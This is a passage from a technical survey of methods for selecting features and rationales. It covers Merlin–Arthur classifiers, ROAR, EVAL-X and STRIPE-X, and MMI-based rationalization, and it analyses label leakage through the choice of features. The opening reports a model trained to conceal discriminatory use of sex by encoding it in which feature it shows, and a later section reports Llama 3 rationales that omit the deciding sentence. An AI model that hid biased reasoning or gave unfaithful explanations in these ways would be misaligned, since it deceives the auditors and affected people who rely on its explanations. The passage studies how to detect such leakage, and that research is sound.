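Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could conceal discrimination. They trained Arthur on US census records to accept only men, to imitate a biased hiring system. Merlin could show one feature per person and was penalised for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin hid sex and signalled it through the choice of feature, showing education for men and working hours for women. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid it again, but completeness fell to 45%.

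For this test, the researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records. When they put these back, Merlin mostly used family relationship and reached 71%. Family relationship is informative about sex, so using it is not leakage, but someone would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

They also compared the bound with measured precision on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 2 and 4. The bound never exceeded the measured value. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels and much too low when Merlin could show only a few. This is evidence that r was small for these digits. The same check is impossible for most images, because measuring precision requires several images that contain exactly the same selected pixels, and in a more complex collection a selection large enough to identify the class rarely occurs twice.

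The method also performs poorly on such collections. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, trained a pixel-based version on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its completeness was 35%, compared with 76% accuracy for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, the figures were 15% and 81%. Soundness was above 96% in both cases, but Arthur can achieve this by often answering "don't know". The precision that the theorem guarantees cannot exceed the completeness, so the guarantee is weak here.

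Their own version first converts each image into scores for a vocabulary of concepts, and Merlin selects 32 of these concepts. Completeness rose to 67% on ImageNet and 83% on CIFAR-100, with soundness above 99.9%. They extend the bound to many classes by comparing each class with all the others. However, they say that κ and α generally cannot be estimated from data, and they use the theory as motivation and do not compute the bound. A concept score depends on the whole image, so a short list of concepts does not show that only a few pixels mattered.

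### Two different guarantees

SUWR guarantees, for any data and any predictor, that the choice of features adds no label information beyond their values. It does not guarantee that the values are informative, since a selector that never shows any features also meets the leak-free condition. With SUWR, one still has to use the predictor's loss on fresh data to judge how much label information the selected values carry.

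The Merlin–Arthur bound concerns how informative the values are, and it allows some leakage. In the three-bit problem without noise, suppose Merlin shows a and b when they agree, and otherwise shows c and the bit it points to. The visible values always determine the label, so Arthur can reach perfect completeness and soundness. But a reader who sees a = 1 and c = 1 and knows Merlin's rule can infer that the hidden bit b is 0, although this adds nothing about the label. The theory also assumes that the input determines the label, so it does not cover the original three-bit problem, which has 10% noise.

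The two routes would require different audits. To check a hiring system that uses SUWR, an auditor could inspect the program and confirm that each selection step receives only the values already visible. For a Merlin–Arthur system, Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that the auditor measure soundness with their own Morgana. The result would be reliable only if that Morgana were about as capable as the company's Merlin.

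## Which tests can tell whether a subset keeps the label information?

Most selectors in use have neither of these guarantees, so users have to measure whether the chosen subsets keep the label information. For a fixed subset, a trained predictor's loss on fresh data gives an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty about the label. Subsets chosen separately for each input are harder to test, because the predictor must make sensible predictions when most features are missing without learning anything about the label from the mask.

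### Scores from the existing classifier

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for rationales that require no new training. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted class on the full text x. Let m(r) be the probability it gives the same class on the rationale r alone, and m(x∖r) the probability on the text without the rationale. Then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r),

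comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r).

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. If the classifier's confidence is 0.95 on a whole review, 0.90 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the rest of the review, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.55. For methods that rank all the words instead of selecting a few, DeYoung and colleagues average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. On film reviews, words ranked by LIME scored 0.093 for sufficiency and 0.187 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.330 and 0.058 for words in random order.

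DeYoung and colleagues meant these two scores to measure faithfulness, though faithfulness scores can conflict. Both scores concern the classifier's decision, so they are evidence about the label only if the classifier's probabilities are correct for fragments as well as whole texts. If the classifier was trained only on whole texts, nothing in its training makes its probabilities correct for fragments.

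Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested image classifiers on altered images with and without retraining. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the label information was still in the remaining pixels, but the original network could not use it.

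### Retraining on the rest, or on the selection

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In every training and test image, the evaluator ranks the pixels by the importance an explanation method gives them and replaces the top share with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the modified images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy gives the explanation method a better score. In the 2018 experiments, the three basic methods they tested did no better than a random ranking.

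ROAR measures how much label information is left outside the selected subset, which can differ greatly from how much the subset contains. In the loan example, annual income alone may be enough to predict default, but removing it leaves monthly income, so accuracy does not fall and ROAR gives the subset the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest removing growing shares of the input until accuracy drops. ROAR makes the opposite error on the parity problem with 100 bits. Removing one bit leaves 99 that carry no label information, so a one-bit subset gets a perfect score even though it carries none either.

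Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, instead train a classifier on only the selected words. Their system, FRESH, uses a separate model to score the words of a text and keeps the highest-scoring words or passage. The paper presents FRESH as a way to build classifiers whose evidence is known. Puli and colleagues describe it as an evaluation that predicts the label from the words outside the selection, but the original paper proposes no such score. With 30% of the words of each film review, the classifier's F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a model given whole reviews. With 20% of the words of single sentences from reviews, it was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a model given whole sentences.

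Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify film reviews from the selected passages. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. The high accuracy on random passages suggests that the reviews are highly redundant. A human reader has not trained with the selector, so cannot have learned an arbitrary code, such as one based on word positions. But prediction-based leakage, as in the example of "terrible", can still lead a reader to the right label for the wrong reason.

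### What a retrained predictor learns from the mask

Retraining makes the predictor familiar with masked inputs, but it also lets it learn the selector's code. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, separate the two sources of information in ROAR. If Z is the altered image and M the mask, then

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z|M) + I(Y;M) − I(Y;M|Z).

The left-hand side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The evaluator wants only I(Y;Z|M), the information that the remaining pixel values add to the mask. If the replacement colour makes the removed pixels easy to recognize, M can be recovered from Z and the last term is zero, so all the label information in the mask counts towards the result.

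A test that removes the selected features can make a good explanation look bad. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and the explanation correctly selects the object. When the object is removed, the blank area still shows where it was, so accuracy does not fall. Rong and colleagues found that masks from real explanation methods are highly informative. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only the masks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw the full images.

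Their own test, ROAD, replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise. This makes the mask harder to recover and the altered images more natural, so the original network can classify them without retraining. Testing one explanation method took 42 seconds instead of 100 minutes. ROAD's rankings correlated at 0.86 or above with rankings from the same procedure with retraining.

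*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a good ROAR or ROAD score is still weak evidence about the model. By the data processing inequality, blurring a map of pixel importance cannot add information about the model that produced it. Yet in the paper's 2026 version, blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur, and the ROAD score in 76 or 78. The reason appears to be the shape of the removed area. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. The rectangle does remove more label information, so the ROAR result is correct about the label here, but it is not evidence about the model, because neither choice of pixels depends on the model.

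### Removing only a little

Another way to deal with unfamiliar masked inputs is to remove fewer features. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes the robust fidelity scores used for graphs, such as molecules, in which the features are edges between nodes. One score is the classifier's accuracy on full graphs minus its average accuracy after a random share of the selected edges is removed. A companion score removes a random share of the other edges instead. Removing a smaller share keeps the altered graphs closer to those the classifier was trained on.

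In F-Fidelity, the evaluator first fine-tunes the classifier on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input, and then never removes more than that share during the test. Because the random masks do not depend on any explanation, the classifier cannot learn a selector's code from them, and the same fine-tuned classifier can test every explanation method.

Zheng and colleagues checked the scores by adding increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from established methods, so they knew the correct ranking. When a test removes the most important pixels first, a rank correlation of −1 with the correct order is perfect. For one explanation method on CIFAR-100, the correlation was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.20 for robust fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR, so ROAR ranked the noisier explanations as better. In the other three image experiments, F-Fidelity and robust fidelity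 both reached −1.

However, if the test limits how much it removes, the classifier never predicts from a small subset alone. If at most 10% of a text may be missing, the score cannot show whether five selected words are sufficient. The score can also favour leakage. In the three-bit problem, where c determines whether the label copies a or b, suppose the test may remove one bit and the classifier handles missing bits perfectly. If a selector selects only the copied bit, removing that bit lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%, a score of 0.4. If a selector also selects c, the test removes one of the two bits at random. Removing c lowers accuracy only to 70%, so this selector averages 0.3 and scores worse than the one that omits c.

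### EVAL-X: predicting from the values alone

*Have We Learned to Explain?* introduces EVAL-X, which addresses both the unfamiliar inputs and the selector's code. EVAL-X trains a predictor on inputs with each feature hidden at random with probability 1/2. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictor learns p(y|x_S) for every subset S. The score is the average log-probability that the predictor gives to the true label when it sees only the selected values. This predictor is the second model that exposed L2X's single-pixel code on handwritten digits.

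Puli and colleagues define two standards for such tests. A test has weak detection if every selector with the best possible score does not leak. It has strong detection if every non-leaking selector scores higher than every leaking one. A test that gives its best score to a leaking selector meets neither standard.

The table applies the tests to four selectors in the three-bit problem, assuming ideal predictors. All figures are in bits. Higher is better for EVAL-X, STRIPE-X and ROAR, which measures uncertainty about the label given the hidden features. Lower is better for retraining on the selection, as in FRESH, because it measures uncertainty about the label given the selected features.

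| Selector | ROAR: uncertainty from hidden features | FRESH: uncertainty from selection | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X, weight 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copied bit only (leaks) | 1 | 0.469 | −0.637 | −1.077 |
| c and the copied bit | 1 | 0.469 | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| Always a | 0.734 | 0.881 | −0.881 | −0.881 |
| Always c | 0.734 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

ROAR has neither weak nor strong detection. Removing the copied bit leaves c and the bit that the label does not copy. c is independent of the label, and the other bit is independent of the label given c. The retrained predictor therefore has a full bit of uncertainty about the label, which is ROAR's best possible score. Puli and colleagues make the same argument for FRESH as they describe it. The version in the original FRESH paper also fails, because its classifier reaches 0.469 bits from the leaking selection, as good as it reaches from the full input.

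EVAL-X has weak detection, meaning that if a selector gets the best possible score, its choice of features leaks no information about the label. A selector's score falls short of the ideal score for the full input by the average KL divergence between p(Y|x) and p(Y|x_S). Showing every feature reduces this shortfall to zero, so a selector with the best score must also have zero shortfall, which requires the two distributions to agree on every input that occurs. All inputs for which the selector shows the same features with the same values then have the same label probabilities, p(y|x_S), so knowing that the selector chose those features adds nothing about the label beyond what their values give.

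EVAL-X does not have strong detection, because it scores the leaking selector higher (−0.637) than the constant choice of c (−1). This matters because explanations have to be short. Puli and colleagues prove that among selectors that show only one feature in this problem, the one that shows the copied bit gets the highest EVAL-X score, even though it leaks.

The experiments in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) show a similar weakness. On the three artificial problems where INVASE often omitted the control-flow feature, its AUROC fell only from 0.803 to 0.740, from 0.806 to 0.783 and from 0.886 to 0.868 when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. EVAL-X exposes a code in which the values are irrelevant much more clearly than one that conceals a control-flow feature.

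### STRIPE-X: a penalty for leakage

Puli and colleagues add a penalty to EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × leakage term.

Let E_S indicate whether the selector chooses the subset S for a given input. The leakage term is the mutual information between E_S and the label given the selected values, I(E_S; Y | x_S), averaged over the selector's explanations. It is zero exactly when the selector does not leak.

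In the three-bit problem, the selector that shows only the copied bit can give the explanation a = 1. The value of a alone leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about the label. Knowing whether the selector would show a also reveals c, which lowers the average uncertainty to 0.734 bits. The difference, 0.147 bits, is the leakage term, and by symmetry it is the same for every explanation from this selector. The selector's STRIPE-X score is therefore −0.637 − 0.147α. This is lower than the score of always showing a when α exceeds about 1.7, and lower than the score of always showing c when α exceeds about 2.5.

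The general proof compares both kinds of selector with −H(Y), the score of an ideal predictor that sees no features. A selector without leakage has no penalty, and an ideal predictor does at least as well with the selected values as without them, so the selector scores at least −H(Y). A leaking selector has an EVAL-X score of at most −H(Y|X), so its penalized score falls below −H(Y) if the penalty weight exceeds I(X;Y) divided by its leakage term. In practice, a penalized score below −H(Y) therefore indicates leakage.

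The necessary weight depends on the leaking selector, and no single weight is large enough for every problem. Suppose we add 100 irrelevant features to the three-bit problem. The selector shows the copied bit and one of these features, which it picks using another irrelevant feature that stays hidden. The mask still reveals c, but the selector now chooses any particular pair only one time in 200, so the leakage term drops to about 0.0008 bits. With a weight of 20, the score is −0.65, well above the threshold of −1 and above the score of always showing a. The score falls below −1 only when the weight exceeds about 430. STRIPE-X can therefore miss leakage if a selector spreads it over many masks.

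### Cats, dogs and film reviews

In 2024, Puli and colleagues tested ROAR, EVAL-X and STRIPE-X on images made of four patches. The two on the left showed colours, and each of the two on the right showed a cat or a dog. If the top left patch was blue, the label recorded whether the top right patch showed a dog. If the top left patch was red, the label depended on the bottom right patch instead.

The scores below are in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so −H(Y), which is −1 bit, becomes −0.69 nats. Higher scores are better in every column. The weight in STRIPE-X is 20.

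| What the selector shows | Leaks? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The colour and the animal patch it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the class | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the likely class | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal patch that the colour points to | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

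ROAR gives two of the three leaking selectors the same score as the best non-leaking one. EVAL-X ranks those two below the best non-leaking selector but above the other one, which always picks the same patch. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three leaking selectors below both non-leaking ones.

Puli and colleagues also trained REAL-X to select one patch. On every image, it selected the animal patch indicated by the colour and left out the colour. In a simulated version of the three-bit problem with two extra noise features, it made the corresponding choice on at least 80% of inputs. REAL-X and EVAL-X train their predictors in the same way, so a good EVAL-X score for REAL-X, such as its 86.7% accuracy on handwritten digits in the 2021 experiments, is not independent evidence that REAL-X avoids leakage.

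The same 2024 paper applied STRIPE-X to the Llama 3 rationales that usually left out the sentence determining which adjective applied to the film. For the review "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow," the model selected only "hollow", or only "resplendent" if the review was followed by an instruction to swap the adjectives. The rationales had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The size of this score is a poor measure of how much information leaked, because STRIPE-X subtracts 20 times the estimated leakage from the EVAL-X score. Since an EVAL-X score cannot exceed zero, the estimated leakage was at most 0.14 nats. The result concerns one model and one prompt from 2024, and newer language models may produce such rationales at a quite different rate.

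### Every score depends on an estimate

The theorems about EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume that the evaluator uses the true p(y|x_S), but in practice a trained model has to estimate it. A poor estimate can only lower the expected score of a fixed subset, but it can also raise the expected score when the subset is chosen separately for each input, because the selector may exploit the model's errors.

In an extreme example from Puli and colleagues, the label is the parity of two fair bits, and the input also contains two noise features. Suppose the estimated model assigns probability 1 to label 1 when given only the first noise feature, and probability 1 to label 0 when given only the second. A selector can then compute the parity and show whichever noise feature makes the model predict the correct label. It gets a perfect EVAL-X score even though neither noise feature is informative about the label.

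Such mistakes are most likely on masks that were rare in training. If a coin toss decides whether to hide each of 784 pixels, training images show 392 pixels on average and almost never fewer than 300. A model trained this way has never been trained on images that show only one pixel, so the problem of unfamiliar inputs returns. Puli and colleagues reduce it by training on the subsets that the selectors can choose, in equal proportions and independently of the input. This is practical only if there are few such subsets.

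Estimating the leakage term requires another model, which uses the selected values to predict whether the selector would choose them, once with the label and once without it. If this model misses a dependence, the penalty is too small. The cats-and-dogs scores suggest that this happened. If the colours and animals are independent and equally common, and each animal is easy to recognize, the true leakage term for the selector that hides the colour is about 0.22 nats. The drop from −0.41 to −0.87 at a weight of 20 implies an estimate of only 0.023. Puli and colleagues used a weight of 20 because it separated selectors already known to leak from those known not to. With a weight of 10, the selector that hides the colour would have scored −0.64 and passed the −0.69 threshold.

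## Why does training for the most informative subset often select the wrong features?

The usual way to select a subset of words from a text is rationalization, which trains a selector and a predictor jointly. As *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes it, the selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale (the selected subset), and the rationale is sampled from these probabilities. Training usually includes one penalty for selecting more or less than a set share of the words and another for splitting the selection into many pieces.

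This approach uses the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion to choose the rationale Z with the highest I(Y;Z), and therefore the lowest H(Y|Z). As in L2X, the predictor's cross-entropy stands in for H(Y|Z) during training. Here, Y is the true label, not a classifier's decision.

Besides leakage through the mask, three other problems can make this training select the wrong features. Much of the recent work on these three comes from one research group, with Wei Liu as first author, and its methods are easiest to tell apart by their abbreviations.

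### Good rationales that the predictor has never seen

The predictor's cross-entropy is H(Y|Z) plus a term for how far its predictions are from the true P(Y|Z). Liu, Deng and colleagues point out that the selector is trained only on this sum, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025). A more informative rationale can therefore have a higher cross-entropy than a less informative one if the predictor has not learned to use it.

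Suppose half the films in a collection are good, and each film has a star rating and a numerical chart position, both recorded as "high" or "low". The rating is high for good films and low for bad ones 70% of the time. The chart number is low for good films and high for bad ones 90% of the time. For simplicity, the predictor receives only "high" or "low", without being told whether it came from the rating or the chart.

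If the selector always shows the rating, the predictor learns that "high" means a 70% chance of a good film, and its loss is 0.881 bits. If the selector then switches to the chart number, the same predictor still treats "high" as a sign of a good film, although a high chart number usually means a bad one. The loss rises to 1.615 bits, of which 0.469 bits come from the uncertainty that remains given the chart number and 1.146 bits from the predictor's wrong probabilities. Because this loss is higher, training moves the selector back to the rating.

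Retraining the predictor after each small change does not solve this. If the selector shows the chart number for a random third of the films, "high" is equally likely to mean good or bad, and even the best predictor has a loss of 1 bit. The loss drops below 0.881 bits only when the selector shows the chart number for more than two thirds of the films.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this problem interlocking and attributes it to the concavity of the training objective. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selector's probabilities. When each selector is paired with its best predictor, the loss is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. A concave loss can have several local minima at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice, and gradient descent may stop at a poor one.

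Liu and colleagues followed standard training on beer reviews, where the label was whether the writer liked the beer's appearance. After about 100 passes through the data, the selections at successive training steps differed by only about 4%, or roughly two words in a review of 256. Training accuracy kept rising, but accuracy on held-out reviews and overlap with human rationales did not. On hotel reviews, the trained predictor was sometimes much less accurate with human rationales than with the words its own selector chose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to misfit, assuming the human rationales are more informative. Leakage could produce the same result, because human rationales would not follow the selector's code.

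A predictor can overfit even to useless selections. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a random 10% of the words in each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. They attribute this to a correlation created by the selection, but the high accuracy did not carry over to held-out reviews, so memorization explains most of it.

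Liu and colleagues tried training the predictor on random selections first and then training the selector against it, much as REAL-X does. This did not work at all on the beer reviews. They blame noise, since people had marked only about 18% of the words as relevant. Their method, VER, replaces 30% of the selected words with random unselected ones during training, so that the predictor also learns from rationales close to the current one. This should help if a better rationale is nearby, which they assume. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) argues that earlier remedies only make interlocking less likely. Its method optimizes the two models separately and uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent.

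### Diminishing returns

The second problem can arise even with a perfect predictor. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half alone shows that the review is positive, so a selector that has found one half gains little by adding the other.

Once the selector has found one part of the rationale, R₁, a second part R₂ adds I(Y;R₂|R₁) bits of information about the label Y. The paper considers cases where this is less than I(Y;R₂), the information R₂ gives on its own. Suppose a review contains three sentences that each match its verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors, and that both verdicts are equally common. The first sentence gives 0.531 bits, the second adds 0.211 and the third adds 0.120. With a length penalty of 0.15 bits per sentence, the best selector would stop at two. The predictor's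 output layer strengthens this effect. Once the predicted probability is close to 1, further evidence hardly changes it, and the gradient that trains the selector is small.

To measure this, Liu and colleagues took human rationales from beer and hotel reviews, replaced some words with random words from the same review, and fed the results to a predictor trained in the standard way. On aroma reviews, the loss fell quickly as the share of original rationale words rose to about 60%, then more slowly. The loss measures the training signal rather than mutual information, because it also depends on how well the predictor fits the data.

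According to the paper's appendix, returns do not always diminish. In a parity problem they increase, because no bit helps until all the others are visible. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) tested a greedy method, which adds one feature at a time, on a problem with 16 features, some of which were useful only as a group. In 28 of the 30 runs where the group had at least three members, the method picked a distractor first and then stopped, because no single member of the group reduced the error.

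Diminishing returns are a problem only when the selected words are meant to list all the evidence. If the missing words add almost no label information, the selected ones are already approximately sufficient for the label.

*Breaking Free from MMI* proposes an alternative called N2R, which trains the selector without using the label. A trained network's weight matrices often respond strongly to only some input directions and map the rest to nearly zero. Inputs that the network has learned to use therefore tend to produce longer vectors in its last hidden layer than unfamiliar inputs do. N2R trains the selector to maximize the logarithm of this vector's length, while the predictor still learns from cross-entropy. In the word-replacement experiment, the length grew faster as the share of genuine words rose. However, no theorem links vector length to label information, and the lengths come from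 a predictor that has learned from the selector's choices.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the overlap between selected and human-marked words. The selectors chose about 15% of each text, and the models were small recurrent networks. The beer reviews came from a version of the dataset filtered to weaken the correlations between aspects.

| Reviews and aspect | Standard training | VER | N2R | N2R and MMI together |
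|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Beer, palate | 51.2 | 59.9 | – | – |
| Hotel, location | 52.6 | 56.1 | – | – |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Combining N2R with MMI works best, probably because MMI gives the stronger signal early in training and vector length the stronger signal later. Some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On aroma, standard training had a standard deviation of 10.4 points over five runs. VER scored 24.1 on a reading-comprehension task and 40.4 on a fact-checking task, both less than a point above the best earlier method.

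### Features that only accompany the cause

The third problem is that a feature can be informative about the label without being a reason for it. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a label for whether a beer smells good. A good brand tends to produce beers that both smell and taste good. In the example, the comments on smell and taste each match the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the label matches the comment on smell 90% of the time. The comment on taste then predicts the smell label correctly 75.6% of the time, although it does not influence that label.

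In this example, smell is still more informative than taste (0.531 bits against 0.198), so MMI would select smell if training found the best solution. But a selector that starts from irrelevant words can improve its score by moving towards words about either smell or taste, and interlocking may then keep it selecting taste. If the comments on taste and smell always agreed, they would be equally informative, and MMI could not distinguish them.

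The 2023 paper proposes minimum conditional dependence (MCD) instead. The aim is to make the label as independent as possible of the unselected text, given the selected text. MCD measures the remaining dependence by the divergence

D(p(Y|X)‖p(Y|X_S)).

For a fixed subset, the average of this divergence is the information gap, H(Y|X_S) − H(Y|X). Because H(Y|X) is the same for every subset, the fixed subset of a given size with the smallest gap also has the most mutual information with the label. MCD and MMI therefore have the same ideal solution for fixed subsets, although the paper presents them as different criteria.

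The practical difference is that the predictor is trained on full texts as well as rationales, and the selector is trained to bring the predictor's probabilities for the two closer together. This makes the predictor less dependent on the selector's choices.

### Why no gap means no missing cause

The causal argument for MCD uses a network of arrows from causes to effects. Selected features "d-separate" the hidden ones from the label if they block every path between the hidden features and the label. A selected feature blocks a path that runs through it, unless both of its arrows on the path point into it. A feature with both arrows pointing into it blocks the path only if neither it nor anything it affects, directly or indirectly, is selected.

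A direct cause has an arrow straight to the label, with no feature in between. If the selection leaves out a direct cause, the selected features cannot block that path. So any selection that d-separates the remaining features from the label must include every direct cause.

The converse needs the assumption that the label does not affect the text. Every path from a hidden feature to the label then goes through one of the label's direct causes, so selecting all the direct causes blocks every path. The direct causes then form a Markov boundary. The boundary for lung cancer was larger because it also contained effects, such as coughing. According to the paper, the assumption fails if someone edits the input after labelling it, as in an artificial data set where the colour of each digit depends on its label.

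The argument further assumes that nothing outside the text directly influences both the text and the label. If the writer of a review also chose the score, the writer's opinion influences both the review and the score, and words that don't affect the score may still add information about it.

The other is causal faithfulness, which is needed because the theorem is about arrows in the causal graph, while MCD measures probabilities. If comments on taste and smell always agreed, selecting taste alone would leave a gap of zero even though smell is the cause. When the conditions hold, a gap of zero guarantees that the selection includes the causes, but only the length penalty keeps other features out.

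### Measuring what the rest of the text loses

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, look at the words outside the rationale. Their method, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), selects the words whose removal changes the label probabilities most:

maximize D(p(Y|X)‖p(Y|X without the selected words)).

Removing the comment on taste changes nothing if the comment on smell is still there, so taste scores no better than noise. The table shows average values in bits for the three criteria in the beer example.

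| Selected feature | MMI: information about the label (higher is better) | MCD: information gap (lower is better) | MRD: information lost by removal (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Something irrelevant | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.198 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Smell | 0.531 | 0 | 0.333 |

With MRD, a selector that starts from irrelevant words can improve its score by switching to smell but not by switching to taste. But this advantage disappears once smell is selected. If the selector can pick a second feature, adding taste raises the MRD score from 0.333 to 0.531 bits, because the remaining text no longer contains taste as a substitute for smell. Under MMI and MCD, adding taste to smell doesn't improve the score.

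MRD ranks subsets by the same quantity as ROAR, so it has the same weaknesses with control-flow features and duplicates.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) adds a second predictor that uses only the words the selector leaves out, and trains the selector to make the first predictor succeed and the second do worse.

The 2024 paper compared standard training, MCD and MRD on unfiltered beer reviews and on hotel reviews. The columns show the share of words selected, and each cell gives the F1 scores for the three methods in that order.

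| Reviews and aspect | About 10% | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 60.0 / 63.9 / 65.7 | 73.5 / 82.3 / 84.1 | 70.3 / 73.4 / 73.5 |
| Beer, aroma | 43.5 / 65.8 / 68.1 | 67.7 / 72.8 / 73.6 | 53.9 / 60.4 / 61.2 |
| Beer, palate | 52.4 / 53.1 / 63.5 | 47.0 / 50.5 / 54.1 | 34.0 / 42.9 / 43.0 |
| Hotel, location | 51.4 / 52.7 / 54.4 | 47.0 / 47.3 / 48.6 | 28.2 / 34.8 / 39.5 |
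| Hotel, service | 43.1 / 44.7 / 46.3 | 40.4 / 41.4 / 44.0 | 21.1 / 32.5 / 35.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 / 35.9 / 36.6 | 30.1 / 30.8 / 31.7 | 23.2 / 25.5 / 28.9 |

MRD scores highest of the three in every cell. On the beer reviews, its lead over MCD is 1.8 to 10.4 points at 10% but less than one point at 30%. One possible explanation is that the larger selection lets correlated words back in, as in the example of taste and smell.

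MCD's advantage over standard training is smaller than first reported. For appearance at 10%, the 2023 paper reported 63.9 for MCD and 23.6 for standard training, but it took the second figure from another paper. In the 2024 comparison, standard training reached 60.0.

The type of network can matter more than the criterion. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on the filtered reviews of appearance, standard training scored 72.3 with a small recurrent network but 14.7 with BERT, a much larger pre-trained language model. MCD scored 80.1 with the recurrent network and 87.1 with BERT. Liu and colleagues warned that results with pre-trained models were very sensitive to training settings. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still describes the rationales from such models as generally worse than those from small recurrent networks,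 and proposes a framework designed for pre-trained models.

### What agreement with human annotation measures

All these F1 scores depend on what the annotators marked. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* explains that the annotators of the beer data labelled each sentence in about 1,000 reviews with the aspect it covers. A selector can therefore score well by using words such as "colour" and "head" to find the sentence about appearance, even if it has not learned which words make the verdict good or bad. The scores do show whether a selector has picked text about the wrong aspect, such as taste instead of smell, which MCD and MRD aim to prevent.

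They contain little evidence about negative beer reviews. The annotated test set for appearance has 923 positive reviews and 13 negative ones.

The highest possible score also depends on the rationale's length. Annotators marked 18.5% of the words for appearance on average. A selector that picks 10% of the words can find at most 54% of the marked ones, which limits its F1 score to about 70, so MRD's 65.7 is close to the maximum. For hotel cleanliness, annotators marked only 8.9% of the words, and a selector that picks 30% cannot score much above 46. Scores can therefore be compared only between methods that select the same share of words on the same data.

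High agreement with annotators is evidence that a rationale is plausible, but low agreement does not prove that it has lost label information. On hotel cleanliness, in the experiments with 15% of the words, standard training had an F1 score of only 35.6 for overlap with the annotators' choices, yet its predictor classified 97.2% of the reviews correctly. The selector may have found other informative words, such as a general complaint about the hotel, or it may have leaked the label through its choice of words, and the F1 score cannot distinguish these cases.

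## How hard is it to find a sufficient subset that exists?

A subset keeps all the label information exactly when the label is independent of the hidden features given the selected ones, but this condition gives no quick way to find such a subset. Trying every subset soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features out of 100, and 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000.

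Most theorems about the search concern the classifier's decision, because anyone who has the classifier can compute its output for any input. These theorems apply to the label only if the label is a known function of the input. Otherwise, researchers also have to estimate the label probabilities from data.

### Reasons for a single decision

The orchid example introduced sufficient reasons, sets of feature values that guarantee a decision. Here a sufficient reason can also include unnecessary features, and it is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee.

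A simple deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason. It starts with all the features and tries removing each one, restoring it if the guarantee fails. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed when more features were fixed is still needed when fewer are. The result may not be the smallest reason. For the plant that the orchid classifier rejected, the lack of sympodial growth was a reason on its own. But if the algorithm tries removing that feature first, it ends with a larger reason, the lack of fragrant flowers together with the lack of large flowers.

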